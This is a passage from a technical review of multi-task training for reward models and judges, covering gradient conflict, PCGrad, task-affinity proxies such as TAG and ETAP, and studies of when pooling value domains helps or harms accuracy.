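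In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese. They varied the weights in the sum by changing French's share of the training data from 10% to 90%. The results formed a curve on which a gain in one language meant a loss in the other. PCGrad and the other special methods all landed on this curve, so a developer could have had the same model by choosing a fixed mix. The special methods' weights barely changed during most runs, so they were close to fixed weights anyway. When Xin and colleagues replaced Chinese with Romanian, for which they had only about 610,000 examples, a fixed split of roughly 30 to 70 gave the best test results in both languages. The special methods stayed near equal weights and did significantly worse.

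Researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. In these experiments, the choice of which three to try changed the results six to seven times as much as the random seed did. Someone who runs several seeds but tries only a few widely spaced learning rates can therefore easily mistake a lucky setting for a better method.

Special methods also slow training, because most of them need a separate gradient for each task. This cut training speed from about 12 steps a second to about 5. In the same training time, Xin and colleagues instead trained a network with four times as many layers using fixed task weights, and it did better along the whole trade-off curve. This agrees with evidence that larger reward models usually lose less from joint training.

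In theory, fixed weights should do well when every loss is convex (bowl-shaped), because every best possible trade-off between the losses is then the minimum of some weighted sum. No optimizer can beat well-chosen weights in that case if training runs to the end. Xin and colleagues state this for convex losses in general. It applies to the linear reward model above because the curvature of its Bradley-Terry loss, σ(w·d)σ(−w·d) times the matrix of products of the entries of d, is never negative in any direction. So if a developer trains only the last layer of a reward model, PCGrad cannot reach a trade-off in training loss that fixed weights cannot. The theorem does not cover a full neural network or accuracy on new pairs.

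### What is missing for reward models

None of these experiments trained a reward model, and direct measurements of gradient conflict in reward models seem scarce. Tanwar and Atanasova studied behaviour and neurons in their reward models, not gradients.

The closest thing to a test is MORE, Zeng and colleagues' method for reweighting preference datasets. Like MGDA, it minimizes the length of the combined gradient. Kurin and colleagues and Xin and colleagues found MGDA, among other methods, no better than plain or weighted sums. MORE slightly raised the smallest reward model's average accuracy but lowered it on some datasets, so it may only have traded accuracy on some datasets for accuracy on others. Only a comparison with a range of fixed weights would show whether MORE improved on the trade-offs those weights can achieve.

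Conflict could matter more for reward models than for Mueller and colleagues' networks, which saw their training data many times and could end up with almost the same training loss but different accuracy on new images. Reward models are usually trained in a single pass, so each pair is new to the model when training reaches it, and slow progress on the training pairs is also slow progress on unseen ones. A conflict that only delays a network with unlimited passes might therefore make a reward model less accurate. However, Xin and colleagues saw very little overfitting with French and Chinese, so their training and test results agreed closely, and special optimizers still did not help.

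A convincing measurement would compare the gradient cosine between domains with the cosine between two batches from the same domain. Gradients from small batches are noisy, and noise in millions of parameters pushes every cosine towards zero. A value of 0.02 between code and safety could mean that the domains are unrelated, or that the batches were too small to detect a relationship. The measurement should also be taken early in training, for many pairs of domains, and reported with the transfer for each pair.

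### Models that write answers

Most recent work on conflict in language models studies policies, the models that write the answers. In reinforcement learning, a policy trains on its own attempts, so its training data changes as it learns, while a scalar reward model trains on a fixed set of pairs. Evidence about policies is therefore only indirect evidence about scalar reward models. It applies more closely to generative judges, because a judge that writes a critique and is rewarded for the right verdict is itself a policy.

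Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics and general chat. They rewarded correct answers in mathematics and used a separate reward model to score the chat. Models trained on both domains did worse than the best single-domain models. Even with 90% mathematics in the mix, the Qwen model did worse than one trained on mathematics alone. In the Llama model, the gradients for the two domains often conflicted and differed in length.

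Training on one domain after the other did not solve the problem. Llama averaged 31.0 on the chat tests when it learned mathematics before chat, and −0.1 when it learned chat first. (One of the tests can give negative scores.) Learning mathematics first can also limit what a model later learns about chat. Qwen trained in this order scored 9.6 points lower on chat than a model trained on chat alone. Cai and colleagues link this limit to a loss of variety in the model's answers, which mathematics training tends to cause.

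Their remedy applies PCGrad separately to each module, such as one layer's attention part. They reason that a conflict in one place shouldn't alter the update everywhere else. These are the average scores, with "overall" including tests of instruction following and general knowledge:

| Training | Llama, maths | Llama, chat | Llama, overall | Qwen, maths | Qwen, chat | Qwen, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
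| Plain mixing | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| PCGrad, whole model | 37.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 |
| PCGrad, by module | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 |

Both versions of PCGrad clearly beat plain mixing overall, which is the strongest recent evidence that removing conflict helps. But ordinary PCGrad comes within 0.1 and 0.7 points of the modular version, and with two domains it only reweights the two gradients. Most of the gain could therefore come from a better balance between mathematics and chat. The gain is also uneven. In Qwen, about three quarters of the modular version's overall gain comes from the chat tests, where AlpacaEval accounts for 11.0 of the 12.6 points gained. Most of the rest comes from instruction following, which rose from 22.1 to 28.2. Cai and colleagues varied the proportions of plain mixing, but their main comparison uses an equal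 mix, so it doesn't show whether well-chosen fixed weights would do as well.

The modular version has a clearer lead with three domains. When Cai and colleagues added instruction following, Llama's overall score was 27.3 with plain mixing, 30.3 with ordinary PCGrad and 32.6 with the modular version. They also found that leaving the normalization layers out of the gradient surgery sharply lowered both mathematics and chat scores, even though those layers have very few parameters.

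### Harm without conflict

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, found the opposite combination, with plenty of harm and hardly any conflict. They studied several rewards for the same answers rather than separate domains. Their theory starts from the total score s that training maximizes. After a small step of size η, the average of reward m changes by about

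η × covariance of r_m and s

where the covariance is over the answers that the policy might give to a prompt, averaged over prompts. A reward rises if the answers with high total scores also tend to do well on that reward. If s is a weighted sum of rewards with weights λ, the covariance splits into

λ_m × variance of r_m + the sum of λ_j × covariance of r_m and r_j over the other rewards

This has the same form as the change in A's loss after a joint step, with the variance corresponding to ‖g_A‖² and the covariances to g_A·g_B. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, one correct and long, the other wrong and short. If correctness and brevity have equal weight, the two effects cancel and the policy doesn't change, but if brevity has twice the weight of correctness, correctness falls.

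Lu and Jiang trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers, clear steps and brevity. Its final accuracy was 35.9%, compared with 53.5% when they rewarded accuracy alone. The gap was smaller early in training, at about 47% against 51%, but accuracy under the combined rewards then fell while clarity and brevity improved. The cosines between the gradients of the three rewards drifted towards zero during training but stayed mostly at or above it in all three models they examined, so a developer monitoring for gradient conflict would not have detected the problem.

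The covariance was not a reliable warning either. It was negative for accuracy on almost none of the training prompts. In a separate test, it was negative for harmlessness on 44% of safety prompts, yet harmlessness stayed at 99.9% throughout. Lu and Jiang point out that their law describes one step, not where training ends up.

The brevity reward is a likely reason for the decline in accuracy. An answer earned this reward if it was shorter than the average of all training answers so far, so the threshold fell as the answers shrank. Their length fell from 989 tokens to 113, which leaves little room to work through a hard problem. Each step towards shorter answers may do no harm to accuracy even though the steps together do. A reward model trained on fixed preference pairs has no threshold that shifts during training, so it won't necessarily fail in this way. The experiment still shows that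 accuracy can fall even when the gradient cosines look harmless.

Special optimizers did not solve the problem. Lu and Jiang tried nine existing methods, four of them gradient-based, and nearly all reduced accuracy on the two Qwen2.5 models. On a Qwen3 model of similar size, only the plain weighted sum reduced accuracy. Their own method, which raises the weight of a reward when its covariance falls too low, increased final accuracy on the first Qwen2.5 model from 35.8% to 43.5%. By then accuracy had 74% of the total weight and brevity had suffered, so this gain too looks largely like the result of choosing different weights.

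### Five domains with little interference

Mixing domains can also go well. For *To Mix or To Merge*, researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and the use of software tools. They compared it with five specialists, each trained from the same starting point:

| Test | Specialist | Joint model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, AIME 2024 | 77.7 | 81.2 | +3.5 |
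| Mathematics, AIME 2025 | 70.4 | 73.4 | +3.0 |
| Code, LiveCodeBench v5 | 65.0 | 63.2 | −1.8 |
| Code, LiveCodeBench v6 | 58.9 | 56.6 | −2.3 |
| Science, Humanity's Last Exam | 6.3 | 7.2 | +0.9 |
| Science, GPQA-Diamond | 53.8 | 53.6 | −0.2 |
| Instructions, IFEval | 90.9 | 93.5 | +2.6 |
| Instructions, IFBench | 59.5 | 61.2 | +1.7 |
| Tool use, BFCL v3 | 59.1 | 60.7 | +1.6 |

The joint model did better than the specialists on six of the nine tests and was clearly worse only on code. It trained for 1,000 steps on all five domains, while each specialist trained for 400 steps on a single domain, so the joint model saw less data from each domain. It took about 64% of the specialists' combined computing time.

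The results for individual problems are more mixed. The paper's text reports that joint training raised the success rate on 16 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and lowered it on 11, but its table shows 12 gains, nine losses and nine ties. The success rate rose by 21 to 50 points on four problems, and those gains together were larger than all the losses combined. The average gain of three points could be luck, because with only 30 problems its standard error is also about three points.

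*To Mix or To Merge* describes gradient interference between the domains as small, but the researchers compared how far each specialist's weights had moved from the starting point rather than measuring gradients. The sets of weights changed by any two specialists overlapped by 45 to 48%, compared with 18% expected by chance, and the changes pointed in slightly similar directions. That makes serious conflict less likely. But a separately trained specialist's total movement is the sum of hundreds of steps, so it is weak evidence about the gradients that two domains produce at the same moment in one joint model.

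Joint training may have harmed Cai and colleagues' models more than the Qwen3 model because they started from base models and combined a yes-or-no reward for mathematics with a learned score for open-ended chat. The Qwen3 model had already been trained on 14 million worked examples from several fields, including chat, and every reward in its joint training came from an automatic check. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time.

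The researchers also tested the Qwen3 models on a task closer to reward modelling, in which each model judged its own solutions from either the final answer alone or the reasoning alone. When judging final answers, the joint model scored 73.9, slightly above the 71.8 of the model before reinforcement learning. When judging reasoning, it scored 58.1, compared with 83.3 before reinforcement learning and between 77.0 and 91.1 for the specialists. Joint training can therefore make a model better at solving problems but much worse at judging solutions. Part of the loss may be due to formatting, since the researchers counted a judgement as negative whenever they could not find a verdict in it. None of these models had been trained as judges, and a model rewarded for correct verdicts in every domain might keep the skill.

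## Task affinity: measuring which domains help each other

A builder with five value domains can group them instead of training one reward model for all five or a separate one for each. One model could score mathematics and code, for example, and another could score the rest. To find good groups, the builder needs to know the task affinity between domains, which is how much training on one helps or harms another.

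Researchers can measure affinity directly by training models on different subsets of the domains and comparing their accuracy. This takes many training runs, since five domains have 31 possible subsets and nine have 511. Computing a proxy during a single run needs less compute, but the proxy may not predict these accuracy differences.

### A proxy from a single run

The best-known proxy belongs to a method called Task Affinity Grouping, or TAG, which Fifty and colleagues at Google introduced in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*. TAG trains one network on all the tasks. At regular intervals it takes a trial step on task i alone, measures task j's loss on the same batch of examples, and undoes the step. The affinity of i onto j is

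Z(i→j) = 1 − (j's loss after the step on i) / (j's loss before it)

and TAG averages this over the whole run. Suppose a step on chat data raises the safety loss from 0.60 to 0.63, while a step on safety data lowers the chat loss from 0.50 to 0.48. Then

Z(chat→safety) = 1 − 0.63/0.60 = −0.05
Z(safety→chat) = 1 − 0.48/0.50 = +0.04

At this point in training, safety data helps chat while chat data harms safety.

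Very small steps could not produce these opposite signs. The inner product that defines gradient conflict is the same in both directions, so a tiny step on either domain changes the other's loss by the same amount. A longer step also depends on how the loss curves:

change in j's loss ≈ −η g_i·g_j + (η²/2) g_iᵀH_j g_i

Here H_j is the matrix of second derivatives of j's loss. In the example, each step might have a first-order effect of −0.02, while curvature adds 0.05 to the safety loss and nothing to the chat loss. Whether the signs differ therefore depends partly on the learning rate.

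For a reward model, TAG has the further problem that loss can rise without accuracy falling. If a training step on chat data shrinks every score gap in the safety data from 1 to 0.9, the Bradley-Terry loss rises from 0.313 to 0.341 and the affinity is −0.09, but the model still ranks every pair correctly.

### Seven combinations of three domains

Quan's comparison of specialists with a joint model was part of a larger experiment that measured affinity by outcome, using all seven combinations of roleplay, casual chat and text creation. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

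| Training data | Roleplay | Chat | Text creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 56.7 | 51.1 | 49.8 |
| Chat | 52.4 | 54.3 | 50.3 |
| Text creation | 50.8 | 51.0 | 58.1 |
| Roleplay and chat | 54.2 | 52.6 | 50.2 |
| Roleplay and text creation | 53.3 | 50.9 | 55.6 |
| Chat and text creation | 51.7 | 52.5 | 56.4 |
| All three | 52.0 | 51.5 | 54.8 |

Quan pooled the training sets, so the total amount of data grew with each added domain. The full dataset has 4,150 roleplay items, 3,315 chat items and 6,498 text creation items, so the three-domain model had over three times as much data as the roleplay specialist. Its lower score therefore cannot be explained by having fewer roleplay examples.

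Accuracies this close to 50% support only modest conclusions. Quan doesn't report the number of test pairs or any repeated runs. With 1,000 pairs, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so we can't tell from the table whether chat (54.2%) helps roleplay more than text creation (53.3%) does. The model trained on chat alone judged roleplay slightly more accurately than the model trained on all three domains.

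The overall direction has more support, because in each domain the specialist beats all three joint models that trained on it. If the four models were equally good, the specialist would come first in all three domains only about one time in 64.

However, another result in the same paper is evidence against interference. Quan also trained a single model on all six categories in the dataset, and it scored 58.2%. The specialists averaged 58.3%, weighted by category size. With larger models, the joint model scored 59.2% and the specialists averaged 59.4% at 7 billion parameters, and both figures were 60.5% at 14 billion. If the test set has the same proportions as the full dataset, joint training barely reduced average accuracy. The roleplay specialist's accuracy differs between the two tables, at 56.7% in one and 57.6% in the other. Testing the seven combinations is a good design, but these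 results don't establish whether the three domains interfere.

### From affinities to groups

Once a builder has the affinities, choosing groups is a search problem. TAG fixes the number of networks and uses exactly one to serve each task, although a task may also help train a network that doesn't serve it. If Quan's figures are accurate, a builder limited to two models should train one on roleplay and the other on chat and text creation. Their average accuracy would be 55.2%, compared with 52.8% for one joint model and 56.4% for three specialists. With many tasks there are too many groupings to check one by one, so researchers use search algorithms that rule out many at once.

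Affinities can also determine how much of each dataset is used to train a single model. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) describes a method that gave no weight to 103 of 309 language tasks because they had strongly negative affinity with almost all the others. Excluding them makes sense if the goal is the best average, but a domain such as safety may be essential even if its affinity with every other domain is negative.

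TAG measures affinity only between pairs of tasks. For a larger group, it estimates the effect on each task by averaging the other tasks' pairwise affinities onto it, which can miss what happens when three or more tasks train together. In Quan's experiment, roleplay lost 2.5 points when trained with chat and 3.4 with text creation, an average of about 3.0, but it lost 4.7 when trained with both. For chat, the average was about 1.8 and the actual loss was 2.8. For text creation, the average was 2.1 and the actual loss was 3.3.

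Pairwise scores can, in principle, completely fail to predict how three domains will interact. In the earlier example of three preference pairs, a linear reward model can satisfy any two but never all three. Similarly, a network might have enough capacity for two domains but not for a third. Pairwise scores can also miss a benefit, if training on a third domain helps the model learn a distinction that the other two need.

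TAG nevertheless produced useful groups in image recognition. On five tasks using photographs of indoor scenes, its groups had a total test loss 10.0% lower than one network trained on all five, and 1.5% lower than separate networks for each task. On nine attributes of celebrity photographs, its groups beat PCGrad.

The best groups also depended on training settings. The Google researchers doubled the learning rate and searched for the best groups by brute force. Under the original settings, those groups did 1.2 to 3.2% worse than the original best groups. TAG's theoretical guarantee covers only the progress made in one step, for convex losses and gradients of equal length. The researchers note that it can fail over a full training run, even with simple quadratic losses.

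### Proxies against real gains

To test TAG's score directly, the Google researchers used it to pick one training partner for each of the nine attributes. They report a correlation of 0.93 between the gains from TAG's partners and those from the best partners. Without one attribute that had an unusually large gain, the correlation falls to about 0.63. TAG picked the best partner for two attributes and the worst for one.

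Later tests were less favourable. Azorin, Gallo and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Match!" A Benchmark of Task Affinity Scores for Joint Learning*, compared six affinity scores with the real gains from training each pair of the five indoor-scene tasks together. Across all pairs, the real gain had a correlation of −0.02 with TAG's score and −0.08 with the cosine between gradients. For individual target tasks, the correlation for TAG's score ranged from −0.66 to 0.97. Selecting partners by TAG's score did not find the best one for any of the five tasks, although for one task the selected partner was almost as good.

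The most accurate score, at 0.47, was label injection, which Azorin and colleagues invented. It measures how much a single-task network improves when given the other task's correct answer as an extra input, and it found the best partner for four of the five tasks. It would be hard to use with most preference data because it needs both kinds of label for the same input, which the Safe RLHF data has.

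The benchmark has only 20 ordered pairs of tasks and one training set-up, but a broader study found a similar weakness. *Task Grouping for Automated Multi-Task Machine Learning via Task Affinity Prediction* (Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka, 2023) used four benchmarks, which involved predicting exam results, molecular binding, the location of landmines and the severity of Parkinson's symptoms. TAG's score correlated highly with the real gain on two of the four but was not generally useful for predicting it. For groups of three or more tasks, the average of the real pairwise gains was a useful predictor on all four. However, measuring those gains meant training a network for every pair of tasks, which required 9,591 networks for the 139 schools in the exam data.

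### Newer estimators

*Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity* (Li, Sharma and Zhang, 2024) presents GRAD-TAE, a method for estimating the outcome of training on a subset of tasks without doing the training. The researchers first train a base model on all tasks. They then assume that further training changes the model's outputs in proportion to the change in its parameters, so a small logistic regression can replace each training run. To capture effects in larger groups, they score each pair of tasks by averaging the estimated results over many random subsets that contain both.

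This approach should suit reward models, because the Bradley-Terry loss already has the form of a logistic regression. If Δ₀ is the base model's score gap for a pair, d the difference between the gradients of the two answers' scores, and δ the change in parameters, the loss after further training is about

ln[1 + exp(−Δ₀ − d·δ)]

A builder could compute d once for every preference pair, then estimate the result for any subset of domains by finding the best δ.

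On a social-network dataset with 100 tasks, GRAD-TAE's estimates had an error of 5.7% relative to full training for pairs of tasks and 2.7% for larger groups. The pairwise estimates took one forty-fifth of the computation. These percentages are based on squared errors, so 5.7% means that a typical estimate is off by about 24% of a typical value. GRAD-TAE also estimates performance itself rather than the gain from joint training, which is usually a small difference between two performances.

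Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2026), in *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, compared both methods with their own, ETAP. ETAP starts with a score similar to TAG's but computes it from gradients that ordinary training already produces. It then trains a few groups of tasks for real and uses the results to correct its predictions. This table shows the correlation between predicted and real gains:

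| Prediction | Celebrity faces | Temperature series | Molecules | Public transport use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, TAG | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Pairs, GRAD-TAE | 0.09 | −0.27 | 0.28 | −0.22 |
| Pairs, ETAP's uncorrected score | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Groups, TAG | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Groups, ETAP with 10 trained groups | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

TAG's score barely predicts the gains on the celebrity data, even though that data uses the same nine attributes as the original TAG experiments. ETAP improves most when it can learn from real outcomes, so a few well-chosen training runs seem to improve predictions more than a better gradient score does. Even so, a correlation of 0.45 explains only about a fifth of the variation in gains.

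*Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the same kind of approximation to reinforcement learning, which is how generative judges are trained. On robot-arm and simple control problems, it was up to 26 times faster than full training. The approximation error was around 2% or less while the parameters stayed within 1% of their starting values, but reached 10% when the parameters had moved by about 5%. The method could therefore be inaccurate for a judge whose parameters change a lot during training.

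### What exists for value domains

No full affinity study of value domains seems to exist. The nearest thing for current judges is an experiment in which Su and colleagues added mathematics, code and safety data one after another to the training of a 7-billion-parameter generative judge. These are the changes in its accuracy on RewardBench, in percentage points, each compared with the previous stage:

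| Data added | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +9.8 | +4.8 | −3.0 |
| Code, with mathematics | −2.5 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Safety, with both | −1.3 | +0.4 | +14.2 |

Mathematics data helped code while code data harmed mathematics, but this is weak evidence of asymmetric affinity because the two effects have different baselines. The gain in code is the difference between a trained judge and an untrained one, and some of it may come from learning how to compare answers and give a verdict, which any domain could teach. The loss in mathematics is the difference between two trained judges. Su and colleagues also added domains in only one order, which covers three of the seven combinations, so the table can't show whether safety data would harm mathematics without code in the mix.

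Other studies train a reward model on one domain and test it on others. *CodeScaler* (2026) presents a reward model trained only on code that scored higher than an established general one on RM-Bench's chat questions (83.0% vs. 80.6%) and mathematics questions (79.9% vs. 75.0%). In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), reward models learned to prefer harmful answers after training on just 1,000 pairs about medicine or finance. The medical version then preferred the harmful answer in 97% of legal pairs but only 55% of relationship pairs, while the financial version preferred it in 100% of legal pairs and 90% of relationship pairs.

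Results like these show that reward models carry standards from one domain to another, but these results can't replace joint training. *From Transfer Probes to Expert Grouping* (2026) notes that Standley and colleagues found no correlation in any of four vision settings between how well learning one task prepares a network for another and how much the two tasks help each other when trained together.

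Researchers could borrow a better design from Siboni and Rostami (2026), who fine-tuned language models 751 times for *A Helps B While B Hurts A*. Each run used 6,000 examples, drawn from a mixture of question types about neuroscience and other medical research. For each question type, they trained on mixtures that excluded it and modeled accuracy on it as a sum of contributions from the types in the mixture. For the largest model, this sum explained 77% of the variation in accuracy across new mixtures, and adding a term for every pair of types raised that to 84%. Replacing an average type with definitions raised accuracy on multi-step questions by 5.3 points, whereas replacing it with multi-step questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points.

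The contributions were similar across models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, so testing mixtures on a small model first may be useful. They were less similar for a second collection of texts, so contributions measured on one set of preference data may not hold for another. Siboni and Rostami also found that 24 randomly chosen runs gave nearly all the predictive benefit of the full set.

A study of five value domains could train a reward model on each of the 31 possible subsets. With three random seeds, that is 93 runs for each model size. The five single-domain models would serve as the specialists, so they would share the joint models' training recipe. One set of runs should hold the amount of data per domain fixed, and another should hold the total fixed. Each domain would also need about 4,000 held-out pairs to bring the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two models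 down to 0.7 points, if the models disagree on a fifth of the pairs.

The runs on all five domains could also record TAG and ETAP scores. TAG measures both tasks' losses on the same examples, so it would need a separate batch of preference pairs from each domain. Comparing the scores with the 31 outcomes would show whether either predicts negative transfer in reward models, which none of these studies has tested.

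## When training on many domains helps

Joint training can also make a reward model more accurate, because different value domains share many criteria. A proof, a program and a reply to a customer should all be correct, answer the question and follow the instructions. A model that has learned to spot factual errors in chat replies may need fewer examples to spot them in summaries. Bai and colleagues' large models learned to judge summaries without getting worse in their other domains, and several later studies report gains, though it is harder to show that the gains came from combining domains.

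### When pooling beats specializing

A simple calculation shows when sharing should pay. Suppose m domains have n preference pairs each, and every domain has its own best weight for one feature, such as factual accuracy. These best weights vary around a common value with variance τ². A specialist estimates its domain's weight with an expected squared error of σ²/n, where σ² is the noise in a single pair. A joint model with one weight for all domains averages the noise over mn pairs but ignores the differences between domains, so its expected squared error is

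σ²/(mn) + τ²(1 − 1/m)

This is smaller than the specialist's error when

τ² < σ²/n

Pooling helps if the domains differ by less than the noise in a specialist's estimate, regardless of how many domains there are. With four domains, σ² = 40 and τ² = 0.01, specialists with 1,000 pairs each have an error of 0.04, compared with 0.0175 for the joint model. With 10,000 pairs each, the specialists' error falls to 0.004 and the joint model's only to 0.0085, so pooling hurts. A network that can tell the domains apart may do better than this joint model, since it can share what the domains have in common and keep what differs.

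Varied data can also stop a model from relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the preferred answer in one dataset but is unrelated to quality. If annotators chose the longer answer in 80% of one dataset's pairs, a specialist can reach 80% accuracy by measuring length. If they chose the shorter answer in 80% of another dataset's pairs, length predicts nothing in the pooled data, and the model has to learn a better predictor.

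The two datasets' gradients conflict on length and cancel. In the earlier two-feature example, cancellation did harm because it removed a useful feature. Here length is a shortcut, so cancelling it can lower accuracy on held-out pairs from the original dataset, where the shortcut still works, and raise accuracy everywhere else.

Preferences about chat may also carry information about correctness. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on chat prompts, using an existing reward model that had no access to reference answers. The language model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost the 79.8% it reached when they trained it on mathematics and checked its answers. They suggest that a good preference model may encode correctness. But mathematics scores rose by similar amounts under every reward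 they tried, so the result is weak evidence about the reward model itself.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used votes on answers in public forums to test how far preferences carry over from one subject to another. They paired answers to the same question that had received different numbers of votes. For each of three forums, they trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 800,000 pairs. Average accuracy over five benchmark scores was 71.7% after training on the StackExchange question-and-answer sites, 62.8% for Quora and 62.3% for Reddit.

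A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board averaged 71.6%. Restricting the data to mathematics therefore barely lowered the average, while switching to another forum lowered it by about nine points. The source of the preferences had a much larger effect than the number of subjects they covered.

The main experiment used about 15 million StackExchange pairs and models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on three kinds of test:

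| Kind of test | What the model has to do | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject well-written answers that contain errors or miss the question | Loss fell steadily at every model size |
| Objective | Pick the correct answer in mathematics, code, science and instruction following | Loss fell on all tests at 72B, on a few at 7B and on none at 1.5B |
| Subjective | Agree with the preferences of people or GPT-4 | No downward trend at any size |

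The adversarial results support the argument about shortcuts. On held-out forum pairs where the preferred answer was longer, the model reached 82% accuracy very early in training and stayed there. Where the preferred answer was shorter, it started at 57% and improved slowly throughout. The model first learned what worked for most pairs, then learned from the exceptions to use something better than length.

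Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that a conflict over style affected the subjective tests. Their model relied less on length and formatting as training went on, while crowdworkers and GPT-4 often favoured long, heavily formatted answers. When they adjusted for style, the 72B model beat the 7B model on most of the subjective tests, but more training data still did not help. They also used the reward models to pick the best of 256 chatbot answers. On Arena-Hard, where the grader is told to look for concise answers, the 72B model's choices kept improving up to 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, which has no such instruction, they were best at 0.6 million. More data from one community made the model better at applying that community's standard, which helped only on tests with a similar standard.

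The forum training also gave reward models a better starting point for ordinary preference data. At 72B, it raised average accuracy over 18 tests by 3.3 points when the researchers then trained on 7,000 pairs from another source, but by only 0.3 points when they trained on 800,000. At 7B, the gains were 2.6 and 1.3 points. This matches the calculation, in which outside data helps most where a domain has little of its own. Safety was an exception, with no consistent improvement at 72B. The models that started from the forum data had also seen 15 million more pairs than the others, so the comparison can't separate the effect of shared structure from that of more data.

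### Judging images and videos together

The clearest reported gains from combining domains come from reward models for images and video. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model called UnifiedReward on about 236,000 examples of four tasks. The model judges answers to questions about an image or a video in the two understanding tasks, and images or videos that another model made from a caption in the two generation tasks.

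Training on video understanding as well as image understanding raised overall accuracy on the image test from 47.4% to 52.7%. Macro accuracy, which gives each category of question equal weight, rose from 46.8% to 55.1%. Training on all four tasks raised both measures to about 66%.

The researchers also tested each specialist on the other tasks, and trained longer versions of the specialists that took as many steps as the joint model:

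| Training data | Image understanding | Video understanding | Image generation | Video generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 29.6 | 48.2 | 53.2 | 50.2 |
| Image understanding | 47.4 | 61.5 | 61.8 | 52.5 |
| Video understanding | 40.2 | 74.2 | 57.5 | 57.8 |
| Image generation | 41.0 | 55.8 | 64.0 | 55.2 |
| Video generation | 36.0 | 62.7 | 60.2 | 62.4 |
| Tested task only, more steps | 49.0 | 75.5 | 65.0 | 63.1 |
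| All four tasks | 66.1 | 84.0 | 70.9 | 79.3 |

Every specialist improved on every task, including the three it had not trained on. The longer training added at most 1.6 points to a specialist, so the joint model's lead of 6 to 17 points does not come from extra steps. (The paper labels the video generation column as one benchmark, GenAI-Bench, but the figures match its results for another, VideoGen-RewardBench.)

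This control does not rule out the amount of data as an explanation, because the longer runs repeated the same examples while the joint model saw new ones. Another experiment in the paper provides better evidence. A joint model trained on 10,000 examples of each task, 40,000 in total, scored 58.1% on image understanding, while a specialist trained on 50,000 examples of that task scored 47.4%. More data cannot explain this gain, since the joint model had fewer examples. On video understanding and image generation, however, the same joint model scored 1.2 and 1.9 points below specialists trained on 51,000 and 68,700 examples.

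The large gain is measured against a weak baseline. In the image test, the model picks the better of two answers, so guessing should score about 50%, but both the starting model and the image specialist scored below that. A model can score below chance if it favours the answer in one position or often fails to give a usable verdict. Any additional judging data might fix such a fault, whether or not the tasks share a standard. Most of the joint model's gain came from questions about hallucination, where the specialist scored only 38.3% and the joint model 78.4%.

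The balance of data between tasks also mattered. With video generation fixed at 10,000 examples, raising each of the other tasks from 10,000 to 30,000 lowered accuracy on video generation from 71.5% to 69.8%. Raising video generation to 30,000 as well brought its accuracy up to 72.9%. The drop is small enough to be chance, but accuracy fell at each step, which suggests that even tasks that help each other can hurt one another when their data is unbalanced.

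### Joint training after reinforcement learning

A more recent study compares specialists and joint judges under two training methods, and finds much smaller gains. Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a 30-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3-VL family and six sets of yes-or-no questions about images. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the recorded verdict. In reinforcement learning, it writes out its reasoning before the verdict, as Su and colleagues' judges do. The scores are macro-F1, which counts both possible verdicts equally even if one is rarer:

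| Question | Supervised, specialist | Supervised, joint | Reinforcement, specialist | Reinforcement, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the image look natural? | 78.6 | 81.8 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Is its technical quality good? | 77.0 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| Is its content plausible? | 78.1 | 81.3 | 82.7 | 81.6 |
| Does it match the text? (SeeTRUE) | 80.4 | 82.3 | 83.4 | 83.7 |
| Does it match the text? (ImageReward) | 65.0 | 63.3 | 65.1 | 65.0 |
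| Is it safe? | 90.3 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 85.2 |
| Mean | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 79.7 |

Under supervised fine-tuning, joint training raised the mean by 1.7 points. The three largest gains were in naturalness, technical quality and plausibility, which come from one benchmark and have the same number of training images. They are probably the same images with different labels, so these domains were unusually close. Under reinforcement learning, joint training changed the mean by −0.2 points. The specialists trained with reinforcement learning had already reached the level of the supervised joint model.

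On the tasks Wu and colleagues' judge trained on, multi-task training and reinforcement learning each added about 1.7 points alone, and combining them added no more than that. For those tasks, their table therefore doesn't support their claim that the judge's performance comes from a synergy between the two. Joint training did let one model replace six with almost no loss in average accuracy, which may be reason enough to use it. Safety lost the most under reinforcement learning.

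### Transfer to a domain without labels

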